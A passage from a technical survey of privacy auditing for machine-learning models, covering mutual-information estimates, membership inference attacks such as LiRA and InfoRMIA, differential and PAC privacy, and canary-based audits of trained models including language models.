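The problem is much easier if the auditor asks about a single record instead of the whole training set. Let B be 1 if the record was in the training set and 0 if not, with equal probability, and let O be whatever the auditor can observe about the model's behavior on that record, such as its loss. For any O, I(B;O) is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

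This removes the large-information barrier. For one bit, the density ratio that an ideal critic learns is

r(b,o) = P(b|o) / P(b) = 2 P(b|o)

which can never exceed 2. Its variance over shuffled pairs, which grows exponentially with the information in general, is therefore at most 1. With 1,000 shuffled pairs, the average that makes MINE and NWJ unstable has a standard deviation of no more than 0.03.

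It also makes the Barber–Agakov bound usable. For scans, that bound needs the unknown entropy H(X), but here the auditor sets the odds and knows that H(B) is ln 2. So

I(B;O) ≥ ln 2 + E[ln q(B|O)]

where q is any model that looks at O and gives a probability that the record was in the training set. The second term is minus the average loss of that model. The critic has become a membership classifier, and the mutual-information estimate is ln 2 minus its loss.

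An auditor can read the same result as an accuracy. The table assumes a classifier whose stated confidence is always equal to its accuracy.

| Accuracy of the membership classifier | Information about B, nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A hidden layer can carry 35 nats of information about a scan without anyone being able to reconstruct the scan well, but 0.37 nats about whether a record was in the training data is enough for an attacker to guess correctly nine times in ten. The average can also hide the worst cases. If an attacker can identify 1% of the training records with certainty and learns nothing about the rest, the average is about 0.007 nats per record.

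The classifier still needs examples in which the auditor knows the value of B. These can come from extra models trained with and without a record, or from many records that the auditor adds at random to a single training run. Experience with activations shows that random assignment is essential.

### Membership inference from activations

O can include the hidden-layer activation that a record produces. The critic is then used to look for signs that the network was trained on the record, rather than to measure how well the activation preserves it.

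Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, found that attacks designed for a model's outputs were "ineffective" when applied to its activations. This may be because, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), the best possible attack depends mainly on the model's loss on the record, so an attacker who sees only the outputs does nearly as well as one who sees everything inside the model.

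Researchers have since returned to activations in language models. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) describes LUMIA, which trains a small classifier on each layer's activations and keeps the best layer's score. The survey notes that activations may not contain enough information for this, and that keeping only the highest score may bias the result. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes memTrace, which combines how activations change through the model with its attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. *AttenMIA* (2026) also uses attention, and *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) looks for signs of training-data membership in the choice of experts in mixture-of-experts models.

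*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains why high scores for detecting training members need careful interpretation. Many benchmarks take their members from text published before a model's training cutoff and their non-members from text published afterwards. The two sets then differ in topic and style, so a classifier can tell them apart without access to the model. A classifier trained on activations will use the same differences.

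Braun illustrates this with an earlier classifier of the same kind. The usual metric is the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and guessing gives 50%. On a benchmark split by date, the classifier reached 69.8%, against 65.5% for the next-best method. On models that researchers had deliberately trained on known test questions, where members and non-members came from the same dataset, it reached 54.0% for questions seen once and 51.9% for questions seen twice. If the classifier were detecting memory, its AUC should have risen with the second exposure.

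Braun then designed a test to separate memory from differences in the text. It trains a linear classifier at every layer and uses the change in accuracy with depth, not the accuracy itself. It subtracts the same curve for two sets of text that the model has not treated differently, then compares the result with those from random shuffles of the member labels. It uses activations from before the answer to each question appears, because otherwise the classifier could detect whether the model gets the answer right.

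In simulations, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one to two percentage points in accuracy between the first layer and the best one. On real language models, it detected no difference in any of the four comparisons with well-matched text or in those on the deliberately contaminated models. One result had looked significant, but its p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the subtracted curve. That uncertainty was 1.3 to 1.56 times as large as the random variation the test had allowed for, so the test is weaker on real models than it was in the simulations.

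Braun leaves open whether language models have an internal signal of familiarity. A linear classifier would miss a nonlinear signal, and these models had seen most of their text only about once among billions of other passages. A neural network trained on a few thousand hospital scans, with dozens of passes over each, probably memorises much more. But those scans could then also be identified from the network's loss, which can be measured without access to any hidden layer.

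## What a mutual-information figure can certify about privacy

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE give lower bounds on mutual information, so a low estimate can't show that a model leaks little. If an auditor trains a critic on a hospital's model and gets 0.01 nats on held-out data, the true information could be 0.01 nats or 200. A high estimate is better evidence, because a lower bound of 2 nats means that at least 2 nats leak, however crude the critic. But a hospital deciding whether to publish a model needs an upper bound on the leak.

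### What a near-zero estimate shows

Politis and Pappas (November 2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, rejected a claim from their own research programme that near-zero MINE estimates for a defended layer certified a small leak. A critic that gives every pair the same score also produces an estimate of zero, even when the layer passes on the whole input. The original study had supported MINE with another estimate, based on a classifier's loss. That estimate is also a lower bound, so it could not set an upper limit on the leak, as that study acknowledged.

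Politis and Pappas call a near-zero estimate a non-detection, meaning that an attack was tried and found no leak. They call a result undetermined if the attack failed its calibration, for example by missing a leak in an unprotected model. Other results are invalid. In one experiment, a coding error shifted the labels by one position. The test was meant to measure whether an attacker could recover the current word, but it measured how well the attacker could predict the next one.

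Proving that a design leaks takes much less testing than proving that it is safe. In one set of experiments on 19 designs, the protocol called for 24 kinds of attack, but only four passed calibration. Those four were enough to reject 13 designs, because a leak that a working attack finds is real whatever the other attacks would have found. They could not have cleared any design, since the other 20 attacks were missing. The remaining six designs failed because the model performed too poorly or gained too little from the server's layers.

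Politis and Pappas chose these cases after they knew the outcomes, so their paper does not show how often other researchers make the same mistakes. The point about near-zero estimates holds whichever cases they chose, because it follows from the direction of the inequality.

### When sampling error breaks the lower bound

Even the lower bound holds only for exact averages, and Iqbal and colleagues estimated 1.83 nats for pure noise. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) use a safer procedure in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*. They compute the Donsker–Varadhan bound on held-out data and subtract a margin that covers the sampling error with a chosen probability. If the result is negative, they report zero.

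The margin depends on how widely the averaged quantity can vary. For example, a classifier might predict whether a record was in the training set, with its probabilities limited to between 10% and 90%. With 10,000 independent held-out trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.027 nats at 95% confidence, so from an estimate of 0.13 nats we can conclude, at that confidence, that at least 0.10 nats leak. The same calculation gives no useful bound for a MINE critic whose scores c run from 0 to 10, because the margin on the average of e^c is about 270, while the true average in the copy example is only 87.

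Running the estimator on shuffled pairs also helps to expose false positives, but not if the samples come from different stages of training. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tested transfer entropy, a related measure of whether one series helps to predict another, on pairs of learning agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. All the agents explored less as training went on, and because of this shared drift, the standard shuffling test found influence in at least 99.95% of pairs. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time cut the rate to between 5% and 6%, close to the 5% that the test allows. An auditor who pools activations from several checkpoints could get false positives for the same reason.

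### Averages and individuals

Mutual information is an average, so it can be tiny even when some people lose their privacy. Suppose 100,000 people were in a training set and another 100,000 were not. An attack that flags 1% of the members and 0.1% of the non-members flags 1,000 members and 100 others, so about 91% of the people it flags were in the training set. If the training data came from a cancer study, the attacker knows the diagnosis of 1,000 people with high confidence.

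The attack looks harmless on average. An attacker who calls flagged records members and all others non-members is right only 50.45% of the time, and the flag carries about 0.002 nats of information about membership per record. Rarer exposure is even harder to see, since one fully exposed record in a million adds only ln 2 / 1,000,000, or about 0.0000007 nats, to the average.

A guaranteed upper limit on mutual information has a similar weakness. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each of 1,000 records goes into the training set, so the full list of members has an entropy of 693 nats. A faulty training procedure publishes the list once in every 89,000 runs and otherwise reveals nothing, so it leaks an average of 693/89,000, or 0.0078 nats. By the PAC Privacy theorem, no attacker can correctly guess whether a given person's record was used more than about 56% of the time. That limit is an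 average over runs, and the run that publishes the list still reveals every member.

### Mutual information and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome, however rare. If an attack flags members ten times as often as non-members, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, unless the definition allows a probability δ of failure.

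A limit on ε also limits mutual information. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, prove that under ε-differential privacy, the output carries at most min(ε, ε²) nats about any one record. The argument starts from two databases that differ in one record:

1. The probability of any output under one database is within a factor e^ε of its probability under the other, so the logarithm of the ratio lies between −ε and ε.
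2. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is the average of that logarithm, so it is at most ε. For small ε it is much smaller, about ε²/2 at most, because both sets of probabilities add up to one and the positive and negative terms largely cancel.
3. The information about the record cannot exceed the largest KL divergence between any two such databases.

At ε = 0.1, a record can leak at most about 0.005 nats. At the Census Bureau's ε of 19.61, the limit is 19.6 nats, enough to single out one value among 300 million.

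Low mutual information does not guarantee differential privacy. Suppose a system holds someone's randomly chosen four-digit PIN, which it publishes with probability 1 in 1,000, and otherwise publishes nothing. The mutual information is only 0.001 × 9.2, or 0.0092 nats, but the system is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε, because it can publish "4821" only if that is the PIN.

Cuff and Yu close much of the gap by changing what the mutual information measures. Let Y be the output, Xᵢ one record and X₋ᵢ all the others. Their version requires

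I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε

for every record i and every possible distribution of the database. The maximum over records and distributions means that a million well-protected people can no longer hide one exposed person. The conditioning on X₋ᵢ means that the attacker already knows everyone else's record. This matters because an output can look harmless without that knowledge. If two people each hold a random bit and the system publishes whether the bits match, the output reveals nothing about either person alone, but it reveals one bit completely to anyone who knows the other.

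This version is weaker than ε-differential privacy and stronger than the common variant with a failure probability δ. When records or outputs can take only finitely many values, it is equivalent to that variant, meaning that tightening either limit enough makes the other as strict as desired. But a worst-case limit of ε nats guarantees only that the probability of any outcome changes by at most √(2ε) when one record changes. To bring that change down to 0.00001, a common choice of δ, the worst-case information would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats, far too small for any estimator to confirm.

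Conditioning on everyone else's entries can also hide a leak. Cuff and Yu give the example of a database in which every entry is the same random bit. In a large database, differential privacy requires very little noise on the published average, so anyone can read off the bit and so everyone's entry. The conditional information is still zero, because someone who knows the other entries already knows the last one. Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, extend the approach to a framework in which the designer chooses what is secret and what is public. They show that the mutual-information version again follows from the original definition, but the reverse holds only under certain conditions.

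### PAC privacy

Xiao and Devadas considered neural estimates of mutual information for privacy and turned them down because nobody can derive a high-confidence bound from them. Their alternative is to set a budget of B nats and add enough noise to stay within it:

1. Draw a secret training set at random from a larger pool, for example by including each record with probability one half.
2. Run the training procedure on many other random draws from the pool and record the outputs.
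3. Compute the covariance of the outputs, which shows how much they vary in each direction.
4. Add Gaussian noise shaped to match that variation, and release the result for the secret set.

The guarantee comes from the Gaussian formula that limited what the clinic's server could learn. If the outputs vary independently along d directions with variances λ₁ to λ_d, the noise along direction i needs a variance of

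√λᵢ × (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d) / 2B

Suppose the output is two numbers, whose standard deviations across training sets are 1 and 0.01. With a mutual-information budget of 0.25 nats, the first needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.42 and the second only 0.14. A procedure whose output barely depends on which records it used needs little noise. Differential privacy must hold for the worst possible dataset, so it usually requires more noise.

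The guarantee requires bounded outputs, and it holds with high confidence rather than certainty because the covariance is estimated from simulations. Random training seeds add a difficulty, because two runs on similar data can end with very different weights. Xiao and Devadas handle this with a simpler method that adds equal noise in every direction, usually more than necessary.

The random draw matters most because the limit protects only what is random in the assumed distribution. If the hospital trains on all its scans, the training set is fixed, and its mutual information with anything else is zero. The hospital could then publish the scans themselves without exceeding the limit.

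### Budgets for predictions and language models

Separate releases can together reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. Cuff and Yu give the example of an encrypted record and its key, which reveal nothing separately but reveal the record together. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) solves this for a company that keeps its model and only answers queries. The company draws the secret training set once, because redrawing it for each query would eventually use almost every record, and an attacker could then simply guess that a person had been included. The company also tracks what an ideal attacker would believe after seeing all the answers so far, and sets the noise for the next answer accordingly. The information budgets for the separate answers then add up, even if the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers.

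On CIFAR-10, this method gave 87.79% accuracy with a mutual-information budget of 2⁻³² nats per query. After a million queries, no attacker could correctly guess whether a given record was in the training data more than 51.08% of the time. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) extends the approach to generated text.

*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies PAC privacy to fine-tuning language models with up to 8 billion parameters, where calculating a covariance over all the weights would take too much computation. The method prepares 128 subsets of the data, with each record in exactly half of them, and secretly chooses one. At each step it shifts all the weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and records in a single bit which shift lowers the loss on the secret subset. If all the subsets that could still be the secret one give the same bit, releasing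 it reveals nothing about which one is secret. If they disagree, the method randomises the bit to stay within the privacy budget.

The table shows how several budgets limit the success rate of an attacker who starts from even odds. The last column gives the ε at which differential privacy sets the same limit.

| Budget, nats | Highest success rate | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 88.1% | 2 |
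| 0.25 | 83.8% | 1.6 |
| 1/128 | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1/1,024 | 52.2% | 0.09 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |

The equivalence holds only for the average success rate. With ε = 0.25, no attack can flag members more than 1.28 times as often as non-members, apart from a tiny δ. But a mutual-information limit of 1/128 nats still allows the attack that flags members ten times as often, because that attack requires only 0.002 nats.

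Ertan and colleagues also offer a version with a budget of zero nats. When the subsets disagree, it releases the majority answer instead of the secret subset's answer. In all 16 settings tested, its accuracy stayed within two points of that of the same training method without privacy. But the majority answer depends on every record in the pool, so the model can still memorise a phone number that appears there. Zero nats means nobody can tell which half of the pool was secret. It does not protect someone who wants to hide that their record was in the pool, because the theorem assumes the attacker already knows the pool.

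### Residual PAC privacy

The Gaussian formula is exact only when the noisy output is Gaussian. Suppose the output is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula gives 2.31 nats, but an output with two possible values can't carry more than 0.69. A designer who relies on the formula therefore adds more noise than the budget requires. Zhang and Vorobeychik also prove that comparing two mechanisms by their budgets can mislead, because the one with the larger budget sometimes leaks less.

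They show that the Gaussian limit exceeds the true information by the KL divergence between the true distribution of the noisy output and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Neural lower bounds can therefore be used to tighten an upper limit. A Donsker–Varadhan critic estimates the excess from below, so subtracting its estimate from the Gaussian limit leaves a number still above the true information. A weak critic subtracts too little, which only leaves the limit looser. The result is a valid upper limit only if it includes the margin for sampling error, and it holds with the probability the auditor chose for that margin.

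Their main proposal, residual PAC privacy, instead sets a target for the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the secret, H(X | output). One network generates noise, and another, a decoder, predicts the secret from the noisy output. Training adjusts the noise until the decoder's average loss reaches the target. In their experiments, this gave better results than earlier PAC methods or differential privacy for the same privacy budget.

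The proof that the target is met exactly assumes the best possible decoder. A weaker decoder's loss overestimates the remaining uncertainty, as in the Barber–Agakov bound, so the output looks safer than it is.

### A lower bound on the attacker's error

*Lower Bounds for the Minimum Mean-Square Error via Neural Network-based Estimation* (Diaz, Kairouz and Sankar, 2021) bounds the attacker's error instead of the information, specifically the smallest mean squared error that any method can achieve when it estimates a secret from an observation. Any trained attacker's error is an upper bound on this minimum, but it is harder to rule out a better attacker. A workshop version, *Neural Network-based Estimation of the MMSE*, cites the growing interest in auditing models for unintended leakage as motivation.

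Their theorem takes the smallest loss that a network with one hidden layer of k neurons can reach on n samples, and subtracts a correction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true minimum error is no lower than the result. The correction is

2(1 + C)² √(2 ln(1/δ) / n) + 4C²/k + 8C/√k

C, called the Barron constant, measures how sharply the ideal guess varies as the observation changes. When C is small, the guess varies smoothly and a network can approximate it well with few neurons, so another attacker is unlikely to do much better than the network.

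Suppose the secret is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the observer sees it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, and the system discards any value beyond ±4. Diaz and colleagues' formulas give a C of at most 1. With a million samples, 10,000 neurons and 95% confidence, the correction subtracted from the best network's loss is 0.10. If that loss is 0.84, close to the true minimum here, no attacker can get a squared error below 0.74. For such a secret the error rate is at least a quarter of the squared error, so every attacker is wrong at least 18% of the time. The best attacker is actually wrong about a third of the time. With C = 10, the correction would be 1.43, and the bound would be useless because the minimum squared error can never exceed 1.

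The theorem requires bounded data and a network that fits its samples as well as any network of its size could, and nobody can normally confirm that a network fits this well. Auditors also rarely know the value of C, which Diaz and colleagues can bound when the system adds Gaussian noise to a single number. Their general bound, however, contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For an activation of 100 numbers, that factor alone is about 3 × 10²⁰.

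### Why these methods cannot check a finished model

All these guarantees depend on randomness deliberately added to the system. PAC privacy requires a secret random draw before training, many further runs to measure how much the output varies, and noise in whatever the hospital releases. Residual PAC privacy also requires samples of the secret and the output, and it changes the noise. Diaz and colleagues' bound becomes practical only when the observer sees a noisy value.

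A hospital that trained a model on all its scans last year has only a single set of weights, with no secret sampling and no added noise. It could draw a secret half of its scans, train again and add noise, but the guarantee would apply to the new model and not to the one already in use.

### What estimates are still good for

Mutual-information estimates can still rank defences when the network and the cut are fixed, as MINE estimates did for Liu and colleagues' small network. An engineer with fifty candidate defences can therefore use them to choose the few worth testing with thorough attacks.

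An estimate can also serve as an early warning. A team that retrains its model every month can rerun the same estimator on each version and investigate if the number jumps. The investigation may waste some time on a false alarm, but it may also catch a mistake before release. The team should not relax its other checks just because the number stays flat.

The best argument for estimates is that they can reveal a leak before anyone has thought of an attack. Someone who writes an attack has to guess what form the leak takes, while a critic is trained to detect any pattern that connects the secret to what the attacker sees. In one experiment that Politis and Pappas re-examined, a client mixed fake rows of activations with real ones to confuse the server. Attacks on the activations stayed within the privacy threshold. But the client also sent back gradients, which were exactly zero for the fake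 rows, so the server could separate real from fake in all 4,096 frames inspected in each run. A critic trained on the gradients and the real-or-fake labels would probably have found this pattern without any hint, though someone would still have had to think of including the gradients.

An estimate that stays positive after subtracting the margin for sampling error also implies that a working attack exists. For a yes-or-no secret, the best attacker's error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. For example, if at least 0.10 nats leak about whether a record was in the training set, and the odds were even beforehand, some attacker can be right at least 57% of the time.

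## Audits that test a trained model for its training records

Auditors usually attack the model directly, so a mutual-information estimate from a hidden layer is worth running only if it reveals leakage these attacks miss, or reveals what they find with less computation.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership attack flags the records on which a model has the lowest loss. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The attack was right about 60% of the time on average, but it could not confidently identify members. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss came from the training set, because some images are so easy that a model has a low loss on them even if it did not train on them.

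Their own attack, LiRA (likelihood-ratio attack), allows for how hard each record is:

1. Train many reference models on similar data, arranged so that half of them train on any given record and half do not.
2. For each record, collect the confidence p that each reference model gives to the correct label, and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not.
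4. Compute the same value for the model under audit, and divide its density under the first Gaussian by its density under the second. A high ratio points to membership.

Suppose a network gives two scans the correct label with 99.3% confidence, which is about 5 on the logit scale. For the first scan, reference models average 6 if they trained on it and 2 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is e⁴, or about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For the second scan, the averages are 6 and 5.5 with the same standard deviation, so the ratio is 0.69, which is almost no evidence. This test is the same one-bit membership classifier as before, but it uses two fitted Gaussians instead of a trained critic.

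Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for CIFAR-10. Each took six minutes to train, so training them all takes about 26 hours on one machine, and the same models can be used to test every record. A version that needs less computation uses only models that did not train on the record being tested, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing a target. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version found at most a fifth fewer training records than the full attack.

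### Why auditors look at low false-positive rates

An attack can look harmless on average and still expose some people with near certainty, as in the cancer-study example. Carlini and colleagues therefore report the share of members an attack finds at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members it wrongly flags.

The table shows how much the choice matters for three attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

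| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Earlier attack on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 99% of the records that LiRA flags are members.

Carlini and colleagues also found that a model with higher test accuracy can leak more about its training data. At low false-positive rates, their CIFAR-10 model, with 90% test accuracy, leaked more than their ImageNet model, with 65%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) nevertheless reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss, and proposes the ratio as a way to monitor risk with little computation. A hospital already knows both losses, but the ratio uses averages, so it cannot show which patients are exposed.

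### InfoRMIA

Nobody can train 256 copies of a large language model for an audit. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, present an attack called InfoRMIA that works with a handful of reference models. It measures how much better a record x explains the trained model θ than other records z from the same population do:

score = ln p(θ|x) − average over z of ln p(θ|z)

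Bayes' rule turns this into quantities that an auditor can compute:

score = ln( p(x|θ) / p(x) ) + KL( p(z) ‖ p(z|θ) )

Here p(x|θ) is the probability that the audited model gives to x, and p(x) is the average probability that the reference models give it. The first term is the information gain, the number of nats by which the surprisal of x is lower under the audited model than under the reference models. The KL term measures how far the audited model's probabilities for the other records differ from those of the reference models.

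Tao and Shokri note that the KL term is the same for every x when the auditor attacks one model with one fixed set of comparison records. The ranking then depends only on the information gain. Their attack still beats its predecessor, RMIA, which scores x by the share of comparison records that x outscores. With 100 comparison records, RMIA can give only 101 different scores. Many members and non-members probably tie for the top score, in which case no threshold gives a very low false-positive rate.

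The table gives the share of members found at 0.1% false positives, with four reference models for each attack.

| Data | RMIA | LiRA | InfoRMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 1.6% | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.0% | 0.12% | 5.82% |
| Shopping records | 0.0% | 0.12% | 0.32% |

On the news articles, the attacks had almost the same AUC (0.877 for RMIA and 0.878 for InfoRMIA), so almost all of InfoRMIA's gain is in the confident guesses. The comparison puts LiRA at a disadvantage because it has to fit its Gaussians to very few points when it has four reference models instead of 256.

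### Scores for single tokens

A language model makes a separate prediction for each token, so an auditor can compute the InfoRMIA score token by token, using the rest of the vocabulary as z. The KL term then differs from token to token. Suppose the next token is a digit of someone's PIN. The reference models give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, while the audited model gives the correct digit 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other nine. The information gain is ln 9, or 2.20 nats, and the KL term is 1.76, so the score is 3.96.

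An attack on whole sequences averages such scores across all tokens, which can hide the private part. If a 100-token message contains a four-digit PIN, where each digit scores 4 and every other token scores 0, the message averages 0.16. A standard disclaimer with no secret in it ranks higher if every token scores 0.5.

Tao and Shokri fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on ai4privacy, a collection of texts with invented personal details at known positions, and found that the scores of whole sequences correlated only weakly with the scores of the private tokens inside them. Two of the ten sequences that looked most memorised contained no private tokens, and private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the others. In a model trained on news articles, the names of people and of works of art had the highest scores. The token-level method helps only an auditor who knows which tokens are sensitive.

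### One training run and many coin flips

On CIFAR-10, LiRA flagged training records 84 times as often as other records, which in differential privacy corresponds to an ε of at least ln 84, or about 4.4. Auditors used to prove such a bound by training hundreds of models with and without a chosen record, because the statistics require independent trials.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get a bound from a single run:

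1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train once on the real data plus the chosen canaries.
3. Give each canary a score, such as how far its loss fell during training.
4. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Compare the guesses with the coins.

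Under ε-differential privacy, a guess about one coin is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 50% at ε = 0, 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2. The guesses are not independent, because they all depend on the same trained model. The proof therefore takes the coins one at a time and shows that, given the guesses and the earlier coins, the odds on the next coin still cannot exceed e^ε to 1. So the chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If the procedure has a failure probability δ, the bound needs an extra term, which is at most 2mδ and usually much smaller.

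Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 750 are right. If δ is ignored, the formula of Steinke and colleagues subtracts 39 correct guesses to allow for luck at 95% confidence. That leaves 711, and ln(0.711/0.289) gives ε ≥ 0.90. Even if all 1,000 guesses were right, the bound would be only 5.8, because the number of guesses limits how large an ε the audit can prove.

The experiments used DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, which caps each record's influence on each training step and adds Gaussian noise. The auditor saw every intermediate version of the weights and could insert canaries with artificial gradients. With 5,000 canaries on CIFAR-10, the audit gave lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for models whose theoretical ε was 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a theoretical ε of 8, the canaries reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

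### The audit as a noisy channel

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the auditor's coin tosses as a message, the training run as a noisy channel and the guesses as the received message. A channel that flips one toss in ten is the worst case that differential privacy allows at ε = ln 9, or about 2.2, and it carries 0.368 nats per coin. At ε = 1, the worst case carries 0.11 nats per coin. A canary audit therefore measures information only about the coins the auditor tossed.

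The paper also points out that the one-run bound is not tight for Gaussian noise, however carefully the auditor tunes it. For example, suppose each coin is 0 or 1 and the auditor sees it with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The best possible guesses are right 69% of the time overall, and the most confident fifth are right 87% of the time. Converting 87% into a bound gives ε = 1.9, but the true ε for this noise is about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. The gap arises because most of the privacy loss comes from rare, extreme outcomes, which barely affect a count of right and wrong guesses.

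*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recovers much of the loss by using the whole trade-off between false positives and missed members that a private algorithm allows. It also accounts for selection. An auditor who keeps the 1,000 most confident guesses out of 10,000 should expect them to be unusually accurate, so the audit should compare them with the best 1,000 of 10,000 from the ideal channel. In simulations with Gaussian noise and enough canaries, the paper's lower bound reached the true ε.

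Xiang and colleagues state their theorem for every private procedure, however the guesses depend on one another, which is too strong. For example, a procedure that publishes all the coin flips in one run out of ten and otherwise reveals nothing satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. With 100 canaries, an auditor gets every guess right at least 10% of the time, but the theorem puts that probability below 10⁻²⁵. In one comparison at δ = 0.1, they criticize the older method for never finding a violation. No sound test at 95% confidence could find one there, because a procedure that satisfies its privacy guarantee can produce a perfect score by chance more than 5% of the time. Their tight results remain credible for procedures that add separate noise for each canary, as in the Gaussian simulations.

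### Using the whole score

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audits DP-SGD using canary scores directly, without turning them into guesses. At each training step, the auditor measures how far the noisy update points in the direction of a canary's gradient, then adds these numbers up over the run to get the canary's score. Because a sum of many small noisy contributions is close to Gaussian, the scores of absent and present canaries form two bell curves, about 1.6 standard deviations apart in the paper's set-up. The auditor fits both curves, allows for sampling error, and computes the smallest ε consistent with them.

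With a theoretical ε of 8, this method gave a lower bound of 6.65. The method of Steinke and colleagues gave 3.33, and an improved method published in 2024 by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues gave 4.70. The difference matters most when an audit is meant to catch faulty code. Agrawal and colleagues introduced three errors into a program that claimed ε = 8. An audit reveals an error only if its lower bound is above 8.

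| Program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real cap on influence | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Records sampled twice as often as planned | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The older method missed all three errors, and the 2024 method missed one. The bound of Steinke and colleagues holds for any procedure. The method of Agrawal and colleagues has more power, but its bound holds only if the scores are Gaussian. They checked that this was true for DP-SGD. Their auditor also has to see the noisy update at every step, which is impossible with a model that has already finished training.

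### Canaries for auditors who see only the final model

Audits give much lower bounds on privacy loss when the auditor sees only the finished model. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, raise these bounds by designing better canaries. A good canary is an image that a model fits much better if it trained on that image. The researchers repeatedly train a small network, calculate how each pixel of each canary affected this difference in fit, and adjust the pixels to increase it. These canaries also work on larger networks trained with DP-SGD.

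On CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 8, the 2024 method gave a lower bound on ε of 0.73 with optimised canaries and 0.41 with random training images. For models first trained on public images, the bounds were 1.21 and 0.69. At ε = 1, the optimised canaries had no consistent advantage. A simpler design that a reviewer suggested did better on CIFAR-10 but worse on two other datasets.

Even the better figure of 0.73 is far below the 6.65 that Agrawal and colleagues reached on the same kind of network. The gap may exist because a finished model reveals much less than the full record of its training, or because attacks on finished models are still poor, and a lower bound cannot show which explanation is right.

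For language models, the canaries are texts. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generate them with the model they are about to fine-tune, set to choose words more randomly than usual. The texts are odd enough to leave a trace but close enough to normal language for the model to learn. Since they contain no private data, an auditor can read them freely and insert them several times.

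One study fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries in the data and another 3,000 left out. Its canaries gave stronger audits than canaries made from random tokens, real emails or filled-in templates of personal details. The most random canaries were best for detecting membership, but moderately random ones were best for testing whether the model could complete a canary from its opening words. In the main experiments each canary appeared ten times, and together they replaced 6.4% of the training data, which is probably more than a company would accept in a model it wanted to sell.

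Mitchell and colleagues also audited 100,000 synthetic emails that the fine-tuned model wrote. They trained a second model on those emails and attacked it. The attack still revealed which canaries the first model had seen, but the signal was clearly weaker than in the first model. Their printed pseudocode also passes the original canaries to the second model, which would reveal them directly. The paper's text describes training on the synthetic emails alone, and the weaker signal suggests that the experiment did this.

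### Results on large language models

Membership attacks have done poorly on language models trained on ordinary web text, which usually retain little of a passage that appears once among billions of others. According to Tao and Shokri, every attack tested in a 2024 benchmark was weak on such models, partly because nobody had good reference models for them. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues addressed this by training their own reference models, with up to a billion parameters, on billions of tokens of web text and running LiRA. The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings.

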